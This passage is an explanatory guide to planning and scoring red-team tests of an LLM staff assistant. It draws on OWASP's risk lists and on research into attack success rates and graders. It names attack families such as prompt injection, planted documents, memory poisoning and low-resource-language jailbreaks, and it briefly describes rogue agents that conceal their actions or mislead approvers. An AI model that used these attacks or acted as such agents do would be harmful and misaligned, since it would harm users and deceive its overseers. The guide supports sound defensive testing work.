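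The row for a single user role is riskier to apply to the staff assistant. Priya and Maria are both ordinary employees, so they have the same role. If the leave tool shows Maria's balance to Priya, access control has failed, but a tester who answered "one role" would have skipped the probes that could reveal the failure. Skipping those probes is safe only when every user may see the same data, so the fourth question above covers records as well as roles.

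In the third row, "injection attacks" presumably means attacks on databases and command lines, since direct prompt injection needs only a prompt. A simple prompt-and-response design can also display its replies on a web page, which may run a script the model has written.

Promptfoo's preset for foundation models may include some plugins that the first row excludes. Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Foundation Models* describes the preset only as a collection that assesses risks in such models, so a tester should check which plugins ran.

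All of these errors come from choosing probes by the target's label instead of its properties. The label "foundation model" usually implies no tools and no private documents, but it doesn't indicate whether the model has memorised text or how much long reasoning costs. Promptfoo already selects some probes by property. For example, its recommended list for RAG systems and agents includes SQL injection, with a note that it applies if the application connects to a SQL database. Choosing every probe in the catalogue this way would work better than either table.

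### OWASP's red-teaming guide

The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from the security organisation OWASP, divides the work by layer into four phases: model evaluation, implementation testing, infrastructure assessment and runtime behaviour. Promptfoo's *OWASP LLM Top 10* summarises these phases and offers a preset for each.

| Phase | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Model | Alignment, robustness, bias and data risks in the base model |
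| Implementation | Guardrails, document retrieval, content filters and access control |
| System | The full application, its supply chain, sandbox escapes and resource limits |
| Runtime | Live use, chains of agents, social engineering and over-reliance by users |

The phases help a team decide where to look and in what order, but not whether a particular weakness can exist in a particular target. For example, the implementation phase covers both content filters and document retrieval. The first version of the staff assistant may have a filter, but it has no documents to retrieve. A tester who ran the whole phase would send retrieval probes that couldn't find anything, while skipping the phase would leave any filter untested. The tester can use the six questions to choose the probes that apply.

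The guide is better at identifying what needs protection. According to Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming*, OWASP considers risks from three perspectives: the operator's security, and users' safety and trust. A company that considers only its own secrets could overlook the risk that an employee loses pay after following bad advice.

The guide also covers weaknesses that no message to the model would reveal. For example, a model file downloaded from the internet can contain malicious code, and Promptfoo has a separate scanner, ModelAudit, to check for it. The company with the staff assistant rents its model and never handles the file, so it doesn't need this scan.

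Sauter reports that OWASP recommends testing RAG systems for factuality, relevance and groundedness. Testers check whether the retrieved text suits the question and supports the response, and whether the response answers the question. These quality checks are worthwhile, but the staff assistant could pass all of them while giving Priya an accurate, well-supported answer about Maria's salary.

OWASP has since produced a longer manual, which was open for public comment in July 2026. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, describes eight phases from planning to repair. In the third, surface mapping, testers map every point where someone can reach or influence the system, along with its data flows, trust boundaries and guardrails. They then apply published lists of threats to this map to produce a test plan. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* similarly starts with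 understanding the system and covers attack scenarios later. Both come close to the relevance rule, because which listed threats matter depends on the system's architecture.

### OWASP's lists of risks

The best-known of those lists is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* says the 2026 edition keeps the ten categories of 2025 but reorders eight and renames one. The next table shows the 2025 order and the new one, as given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and adds, for each risk, a property that would make it relevant.

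| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | Relevant if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | An attacker's text can reach the model |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | The system can reveal private data |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | The model can act through tools |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Models, data or tools come from outside |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | An attacker can influence training data or documents |
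| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Requests use money or limited capacity |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | People rely on the answers |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | The model's input contains text that users should not see |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | The system searches documents by embeddings |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | A page or program processes the output |

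The wider definitions help more in choosing probes than the new order does. Hidden context now includes any text behind the interface that an attacker can read back, so for the staff assistant it covers retrieved passages as well as the written instructions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that improper output handling now explicitly covers pages that fetch content automatically, which is the weakness that lets data leak through images.

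Improper output handling fell from fifth to last in the ranking, but the ranking describes applications in general. A company whose chat page loads images from any website should still test for it early.

The evidence behind the ranking has improved but is uneven. OWASP still relies mainly on a vote by its community, but for 2026 it compared the vote with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, misinformation ranked far higher in the incidents than in the vote. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity writes that the vote and the incident data matched most clearly on excessive agency. Public databases depend on people reporting flaws, so they probably miss most permission errors in private applications like the staff assistant.

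The renumbering can also cause confusion. Promptfoo's guide still presented the 2025 list as current in September 2026. Its shorthand `owasp:llm:06` selects tests for excessive agency, but the sixth risk in the 2026 list is unbounded consumption. A results page that lists "LLM06" as covered therefore needs to give the list's year.

#### The list for agents

OWASP has a separate list for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce ten risks. Several match the six questions, including tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, and memory poisoning. The others suggest further questions for a tester to ask about an agent:

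- Can it run code? If so, test for unexpected code execution.
- Does it exchange messages with other agents? A forged message could misdirect them, and one agent's error could spread to the rest.
- Does a person approve its actions after reading its explanation? A confident but misleading explanation could win approval for a harmful action.

The staff assistant can't run code. The second question would matter if the company connected the assistant to the agent that screens CVs, and the third matters if managers approve leave based on its summaries.

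Rogue agents, the last risk on the list, are agents that conceal what they do or pursue their own course. This can happen without an attacker, so a tester would look for it by giving the agent ordinary tasks and reading the trace. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that none of the ten risks is theoretical, but their announcement names an example for only six. The four without one are identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, and the exploitation of human trust.

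### A test plan for the staff assistant

The company can use these questions to build its plan one version at a time. Each version keeps the probe families from the previous version, because adding a component can change their results. For instance, adding document retrieval made some models answer harmful questions they had previously refused.

| Version | Family added | Reason | Access needed |
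|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Harmful content | Employees can type any request | The provider's endpoint, with the company's instructions |
| 1. Model | Bias | Advice on employment should not depend on an employee's group | The same endpoint, with pairs of matched questions |
| 1. Model | Invented facts | Employees may act on a false rule | The same endpoint, with correct answers for checking |
| 1. Model | Excessive reasoning | The company pays for the text the model produces | Token counts for each reply |
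| 2. RAG | Document extraction | Personnel files are now searchable | Two accounts with different permissions, and a fictitious employee's file |
| 2. RAG | Planted documents (false facts and hidden instructions) | Applicants can get text into the corpus | A writable copy of the corpus, and the list of retrieved chunks |
| 2. RAG | Invented sources | Employees trust answers that cite the handbook | The real documents |
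| 3. Agent | Other employees' leave records | The leave tool accepts any staff number | Two ordinary accounts, and the trace |
| 3. Agent | Forbidden operations | Only managers may approve leave | Employee and manager accounts, and a test booking system |
| 3. Agent | Memory poisoning | A saved note can affect later conversations | A test store that the tester resets after the second conversation |
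| 4. Web application | Leaks between sessions | The server stores conversations and replies | Two logged-in accounts with different leave balances |
| 4. Web application | Unsafe display of replies | The page turns replies into links and images | An automated browser, and a trap address |

Each omission also needs a reason. The plan has no probes for server-side request forgery because no tool fetches an address that the user or model supplies. It has none for SQL injection, on the assumption that the leave tool runs a fixed query and accepts only a staff number and dates. A developer should confirm both points in the code. The plan leaves out model identification because the company doesn't mind if employees learn which model it rents. It also leaves out probes for memorised training data, which would be a priority for the model's provider, and for this company if it ever fine-tuned the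 model on personnel files.

Adding a database search tool that writes its own queries would reverse the decision on SQL injection, even though the company would still call the target an agent.

### The size of the run

A Promptfoo example file on DagsHub gives a formula for the number of tests:

`tests = probes per family × families × (1 + delivery strategies)`

The 1 stands for the original probe, sent unchanged. With 12 families and 5 probes in each, the company has 60 base probes. If it also sends each one in three other forms, such as a translation, a role-play and an encoded version, it runs 5 × 12 × (1 + 3) = 240 tests. The same settings give 80 tests for the first version of the assistant, 140 for the second and 200 for the third.

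The formula counts tests, not messages. A test for leaks between sessions needs at least two messages, and a gradual attack may need ten. If the company repeats three families from a second account (document extraction, other employees' records and forbidden operations), it adds 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 tests, for a total of 300. Repeating all 12 families would add 240, mostly for questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking.

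In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present an agent from the security company Dreadnode that can draw on more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of transforming a prompt. Pairing every attack with every transformation would produce over 20,000 combinations for a single goal, which is unmanageable without selection. They argue that choosing among so many techniques already overwhelms operators, and that each new capability of the target makes the choice harder. They therefore let the operator describe a goal in ordinary language and have the agent choose the attacks.

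That could save a lot of work, but their case study doesn't test the hardest part of the choice. They report an attack success rate (ASR) of about 85% against Llama Scout, a bare model from Meta with no documents, tools or user roles. The result therefore can't show whether the agent would pick suitable probes for a system that has them.

### Too many probes or too few

Promptfoo recommends starting with a limited set of plugins, because each addition requires more model calls and lengthens the run. If each test of the staff assistant takes ten seconds and the tool runs them one at a time, the 240 tests take 40 minutes. Five probes from each of the 157 plugins, in the same four forms, would make 3,140 tests and take nearly nine hours.

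Reviewing flagged replies usually costs more than computer time. If the grader wrongly flags 3% of safe replies, the company can expect up to about 7 false alarms from 240 tests and 94 from 3,140, and someone has to read each one. Irrelevant probe families can add further false alarms, because a grader may mistake an invented answer for a real leak.

Irrelevant probes can make a system look safer. If 24 of 240 probes succeed, the attack success rate is 10%. Adding 240 irrelevant probes that cannot succeed lowers it to 5% without any change to the system.

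Testing too little is harder to notice, because an omitted family leaves no failed tests. An included family may also have too few probes. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of exposing a weakness, five probes would all miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Sending each probe in four forms gives 20 tests, which would all miss it 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). With 60 tests, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

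The company can't run 60 tests for every risk, and it doesn't need to. Sauter advises against giving every risk equal weight. For the staff assistant, the most damaging failures are leaked salaries and changes to colleagues' leave, so the company could triple the probes for document extraction and forbidden operations. This would raise the total from 240 tests to 320.

When it is unclear whether a family is relevant, it is usually better to include it. Its 20 tests take the staff assistant less than four minutes, plus the time to read an occasional false alarm, while omitting them could leave a route to every salary in the company untested. This doesn't justify running all 157 plugins in the catalogue, because it is clear whether most of them are relevant. An assistant that only handles leave doesn't need tests for pharmacy dosages or housing advertisements.

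The answers can change after the first run. Sauter suggests running red teams again whenever the company adds sources to a RAG system or deploys a new model. Repeating the old plan may not be enough. If the company starts indexing emails from customers, many more outsiders can write to the corpus, and the tester needs new planted documents that imitate those emails. The company should answer the questions again before each new run.

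## What a test score says about a target

At the end of a run, the company has an attack success rate (ASR), say 10%. This rate depends on the target, the probes, the attempt budget (the number of tries allowed for each attack goal) and the grader. Changing just one of these can change the rate.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares an ASR to the survival rate in a clinical trial. Doctors want to know what will happen to patients outside the trial, and the trial's survival rate only estimates that. An ASR similarly estimates how often attacks of a certain kind would succeed. It means little until the tester specifies which attacks, how many attempts and what counts as success.

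### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

`1 − (1 − p)^k`

If each message has an independent 5% chance of success, an employee who tries 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Both percentages can describe the same assistant.

Confusing success on one try with success on at least one of many tries can make one attack look far better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG, a rival. For each request, their method's score used the best of 392 responses, while GCG had only one. *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, from Promptfoo, calculates that an attack that works 1% of the time would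 score 98% with 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested requests without any jailbreak, sending each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

Real attempts are rarely independent and equally likely to succeed, partly because goals differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on half of the goals and never on the other half. The average is still 5%, but the ASR after 20 attempts per goal is about 44%, because more attempts don't help with the goals that attacks never achieve. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) similarly attributes the slow growth of average success to a tail of requests with very low success rates.

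Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for this by fitting a distribution of success rates across requests. They use the measured ASR after n attempts to estimate the ASR after a larger number, N:

`ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α`

The fitted α determines how quickly the share of unsuccessful goals shrinks as attempts increase. If the ASR is 60% after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 84%, whereas the simple formula would give over 99.9%. In the reported tests, the average error at 1,000 attempts was under 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. A fitted α applies only to the requests, attack, target and grader that produced it.

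Attempts can also be near copies of one another. One attack tested in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) sent the same prompt 100 times to a target running at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the replies differed only because of small irregularities in the server's processing. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct replies each goal produced. By contrast, a program that revises its probe after each refusal may be more likely to succeed on later attempts. The company should therefore measure the ASR at several budgets, such as 1, 5 and 20 attempts, instead of calculating it from a single p.

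### How a comparison can rank targets wrongly

Suppose the company is choosing between two assistants, A and B, and A is safer. Each row of the table contains one mistake that makes B look safer.

| Mistake | Assistant A | Assistant B | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different mix of probes | 80 extraction probes (30% succeed) and 20 harmful-content probes (5% succeed) | 20 extraction probes (40% succeed) and 80 harmful-content probes (10% succeed) | A 25%, B 16% |
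| Different budgets | 5% per attempt, 20 attempts | 10% per attempt, 5 attempts | A 64%, B 41% |
| Errors counted as failed attacks | 30 successes from 200 probes, no errors | 24 successes from 200 probes, 80 of which never reached the assistant | A 15%, B 12% |
| Unequal grading errors | True rate of 50% | True rate of 60% | A 60%, B 52% |

The first mistake, comparing scores from different sets of probes, is easy to make when a tool selects probes to suit each target. For example, Promptfoo marks memory poisoning as relevant to agents but not to chatbots. A company comparing an agent with a chatbot should therefore use only the probe families that apply to both.

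The choice of attack can also change the ranking of targets. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allowed every automated attack up to 100 calls to the target per request. When the attack made small random changes to the prompt, both of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models had a higher ASR (92.0% and 71.0%) than GPT-4o (54.5%). With PAIR, which uses a second model to revise the prompt, both gpt-oss models had a lower ASR (41.0% and 30.5%) than GPT-4o (78.5%).

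The budget also affected which attack looked stronger. Against Llama-3.1-8B, an attack called TAP led the random changes 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls but trailed 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. He and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve across budgets.

In the third row, leaving out the connection errors raises B's ASR to 20% (24/120) and restores the correct order.

### Graders that disagree

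The last row of the table follows from a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for the expected score:

`Expected ASR = t × α + f × (1 − α)`

Here α is the true success rate, not the fitted value in the previous formula. The grader correctly flags a share t of the successful attacks and wrongly flags a share f of the failed ones. For assistant A, t is 90% and f is 30%, so a true rate of 50% is measured as 60%. For assistant B, t is 76% and f is 16%, so a true rate of 60% is measured as 52%. The same grader can have different error rates on two targets because their replies differ in length or style.

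Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which changing the grader reversed the ranking of two models. With fixed rules as the grader, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three graders on eight attacks against three small open models. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. It scored 96.0% with a grader that looked only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language-model grader that also assessed how specific and convincing the answer was. Of 50 replies checked from one target model, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor an answer.

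Nguyen and colleagues' results also show how a grader can create a difference between targets. With an attack that rewrites the request, grading by refusal phrases gave similar scores for Vicuna-7B (98%) and Qwen3-8B (100%), while grading by a language model gave 64% and 4%. The grading model was Qwen3-30B, from the same family as Qwen3-8B, and the researchers had no human labels to establish which grader was right.

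*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders with human labels on two sets of replies, 730 in all. The best grader, JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores each one, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. JailbreakBench's grader agreed on 85.5% of the second set, but about a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures according to the human labels. The replies were all in English and came from older models. The developers of two of the graders had created the datasets, though JADES performed best on both.

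#### Correcting for grading errors

A tester can label a sample of replies by hand, estimate t and f, and rearrange the formula:

`Estimated true rate = (ASR − f) / (t − f)`

If t is 90% and f is 5%, a measured ASR of 15% becomes about 12%, and a measured ASR of 5% becomes zero. The tester needs a separate sample for each target.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends reporting the grader's precision and recall on hand-labelled replies. Adding harmless framing around harmful text changed the verdicts of language-model graders 57% to 100% of the time. A target that habitually adds disclaimers could therefore look safer than it is.

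Repeated attempts make false alarms more serious. If the grader wrongly flags 3% of safe replies and its errors are independent, a goal that no attack achieves has a 46% chance of counting as a success after 20 attempts (1 − 0.97²⁰).

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts a success only when at least four of five grading models from different vendors agree. It keeps every verdict so that others can apply a different rule. Requiring agreement removes many false alarms but may also reject real successes, so the resulting attack success rate isn't directly comparable with one from a single grader.

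### Conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing scores. Conceptual coherence requires the scores to estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. Different probe mixes and budgets violate it. Measurement validity requires each score to measure its quantity accurately, which connection errors and unequal grading errors prevent.

The probes must also represent the harm the tester claims to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined Chu and colleagues' collection of 160 requests that supposedly broke AI providers' rules. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly acceptable for two. A high score on such requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

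Identical test procedures are neither necessary nor sufficient for two scores to be comparable. To compare the English and French versions of its assistant, a company needs different probes for each but the same definition of a leak. Scores for different risks are also hard to compare. If a system scores 20% on extraction and 5% on bias, the bias probes may be weaker.

Promptfoo sets more practical conditions, based on the attempt budget, the prompt set and the grader. It lists nine questions about a reported ASR, such as whether the attack stopped at the first success and which version of the policy defined harm. If a paper does not include the answers, Promptfoo recommends treating its ASR as a rough indication and not comparing it with others.

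Promptfoo also suggests running the probes without a delivery strategy and treating a high score as a sign of poor probes or grading criteria. That makes sense for a test of refusals, but if the staff assistant has no working permission check, a plain request for Maria's salary may succeed. The company should read the replies before concluding that the probes or grading criteria are poor.

### A score of zero

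Suppose none of 60 probes succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting it to 5% gives the upper end of a 95% confidence bound:

`(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n`

This approximation is called the rule of three. For n = 60 it gives 5%, and the exact value is 4.9%. A success rate above about 5% would probably have produced at least one success in the company's test. The rate could still be above zero, and even a 5% rate gives a persistent employee a good chance of success. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 trials without a success.

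The bound assumes that the 60 probes are a random sample of the attacks the company cares about. It doesn't apply to a probe family that the tester left out, a delivery strategy that the tool doesn't offer, or an attacker who studies the replies and adapts. For example, 60 English messages typed by an ordinary employee give no bound for attacks that use a planted CV.

The number of independent trials may also be smaller than the number of tests. If the company made the 60 tests by sending 15 probes in four forms each, and the forms of each probe always succeed or fail together, n is 15 and the bound is about 20%. The bound also rises if the grader misses real successes. If it detects only 80% of them, the bound for 60 independent trials rises from 5% to about 6% (3/(60 × 0.8)).

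### When a score expires

A score applies to the version of the target that the company tested. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes that can occur in a deployed system, including a refreshed document index, an edited prompt, a changed tool and an update by an outside supplier. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty update fills a legal assistant's index with outdated case law, and the assistant begins to cite it.

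Not every change requires a complete new test.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every probe family that involves the model, and the hand-labelled check of the grader | Direct tests of permission checks in ordinary code |
| Edited system prompt | All probes for the edited rules, a sample from every other family, and ordinary tasks | Direct tests of code and of the document search |
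| Added tool | Forbidden operations, access to other people's data and indirect injection through the tool's output, plus a sample from other families | Direct tests of the existing tools, if their code and permissions are unchanged |
| New documents | Document extraction, access across roles, planted documents and invented sources | Direct tests of tools that don't use the documents |
| New grader or criteria | None, if the company kept the replies and traces, but it must regrade both old and new results | The stored replies and traces |

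The samples are necessary because a change in one place, such as a new tool description, can affect unrelated answers. If a sample produces an unexpected success, the company should repeat the whole family.

New documents often arrive daily, so repeating the tests after each one is impractical. The company can run automatic permission checks on every new file and repeat the probes on a schedule, or sooner if it adds a new source.

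Old probes also become less informative. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a benchmark can no longer be used to compare versions if the developer has trained the newer one on it. A filter written to block last month's probes creates a similar problem. The company should keep a fixed set of probes to detect old weaknesses that return, and generate a fresh set for each test to look for new ones.

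Small changes in the ASR may be due to chance. If 24 of 240 independent probes succeed before a repair and 15 of 240 succeed afterwards, the ASR falls from 10% to about 6%. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about one time in eight even if the repair had no effect. When both runs use the same probes, the company can check which ones changed from success to failure and rerun those several times.

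### What a report must record

Another tester needs enough information to rebuild the target and repeat the measurement.

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Components under test, and any that the tester omitted, replaced or could not access |
| Model | Provider, endpoint, exact version if available, test date, sampling settings, reasoning effort and the result of any identity check |
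| Instructions and code | Full system prompt, code version, filters and their settings |
| Documents | A copy or dated snapshot of the collection, the chunking and search settings, and the permissions |
| Tools | Descriptions, versions, permissions, and whether each is live or simulated |
| User and state | Account and role, test data, stored memory, and when the tester resets them |
| Probes | Exact text or files, delivery strategies, the version of the generator, and families that the tool skipped |
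| Budget | Attempts and turns per goal, stopping rule, and median attempts to success |
| Grader | Model and version, criteria, error rates on hand-labelled replies, and individual verdicts |
| Results | Counts of successes, failures, blocked probes and errors, with the denominator for each rate |
| Evidence | Replies, retrieved chunks, traces and changes to the environment |

Much of this material is sensitive, so the company might keep the full record internally and publish a summary. A useful summary still describes the measurement: "From an ordinary employee's account, attacks achieved 6 of 40 salary goals at least once in 20 attempts (15%), and two people confirmed each success."

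### Monitoring after deployment

Zhang and colleagues object in a February 2026 position paper that red teaming is "intrinsically episodic and anticipatory". Tests happen at intervals and cover only the attacks that testers foresee, while new attacks appear during continuous use. They consider red teaming necessary, but argue that deployed applications also need system-level monitoring. For the staff assistant, such monitoring could check every retrieved document against the user's permissions, or flag a stored reply that the server sends to the wrong session.

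Testing at every release partly answers this objection. It can detect a known weakness that has returned, and it lets the company examine a new tool or document source before employees use it. Scheduled tests between releases can detect some changes by the model's provider. Tests can also use a fictitious employee's salary to find a leak before a real salary gets out.

The objection is correct about what testing can cover, even with frequent releases. Repeated testing can't cover an attack that nobody has thought of, or a malicious document that arrives an hour after the run. It may miss behaviour that becomes suspicious only over time, such as an employee extracting one colleague's salary each week. The live system may also have a permission error that the test copy lacks.

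Monitoring has some of the same limits. Zhang and colleagues organise their signals around 14 threat categories defined in advance, so their scheme also depends partly on anticipating attacks, although searching for unusual behaviour could catch some unfamiliar ones. They acknowledge that strict detection rules can flag legitimate requests, and that closed models restrict what outsiders can observe. An alert may also come too late to stop a salary from leaking. The paper doesn't measure how many attacks the scheme would detect.

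The company can use testing and monitoring to improve each other. When monitoring reveals a new attack, the red team can turn it into a probe family for the next release. The red team can also send probes known to succeed to a monitored test copy and check whether they trigger an alert.
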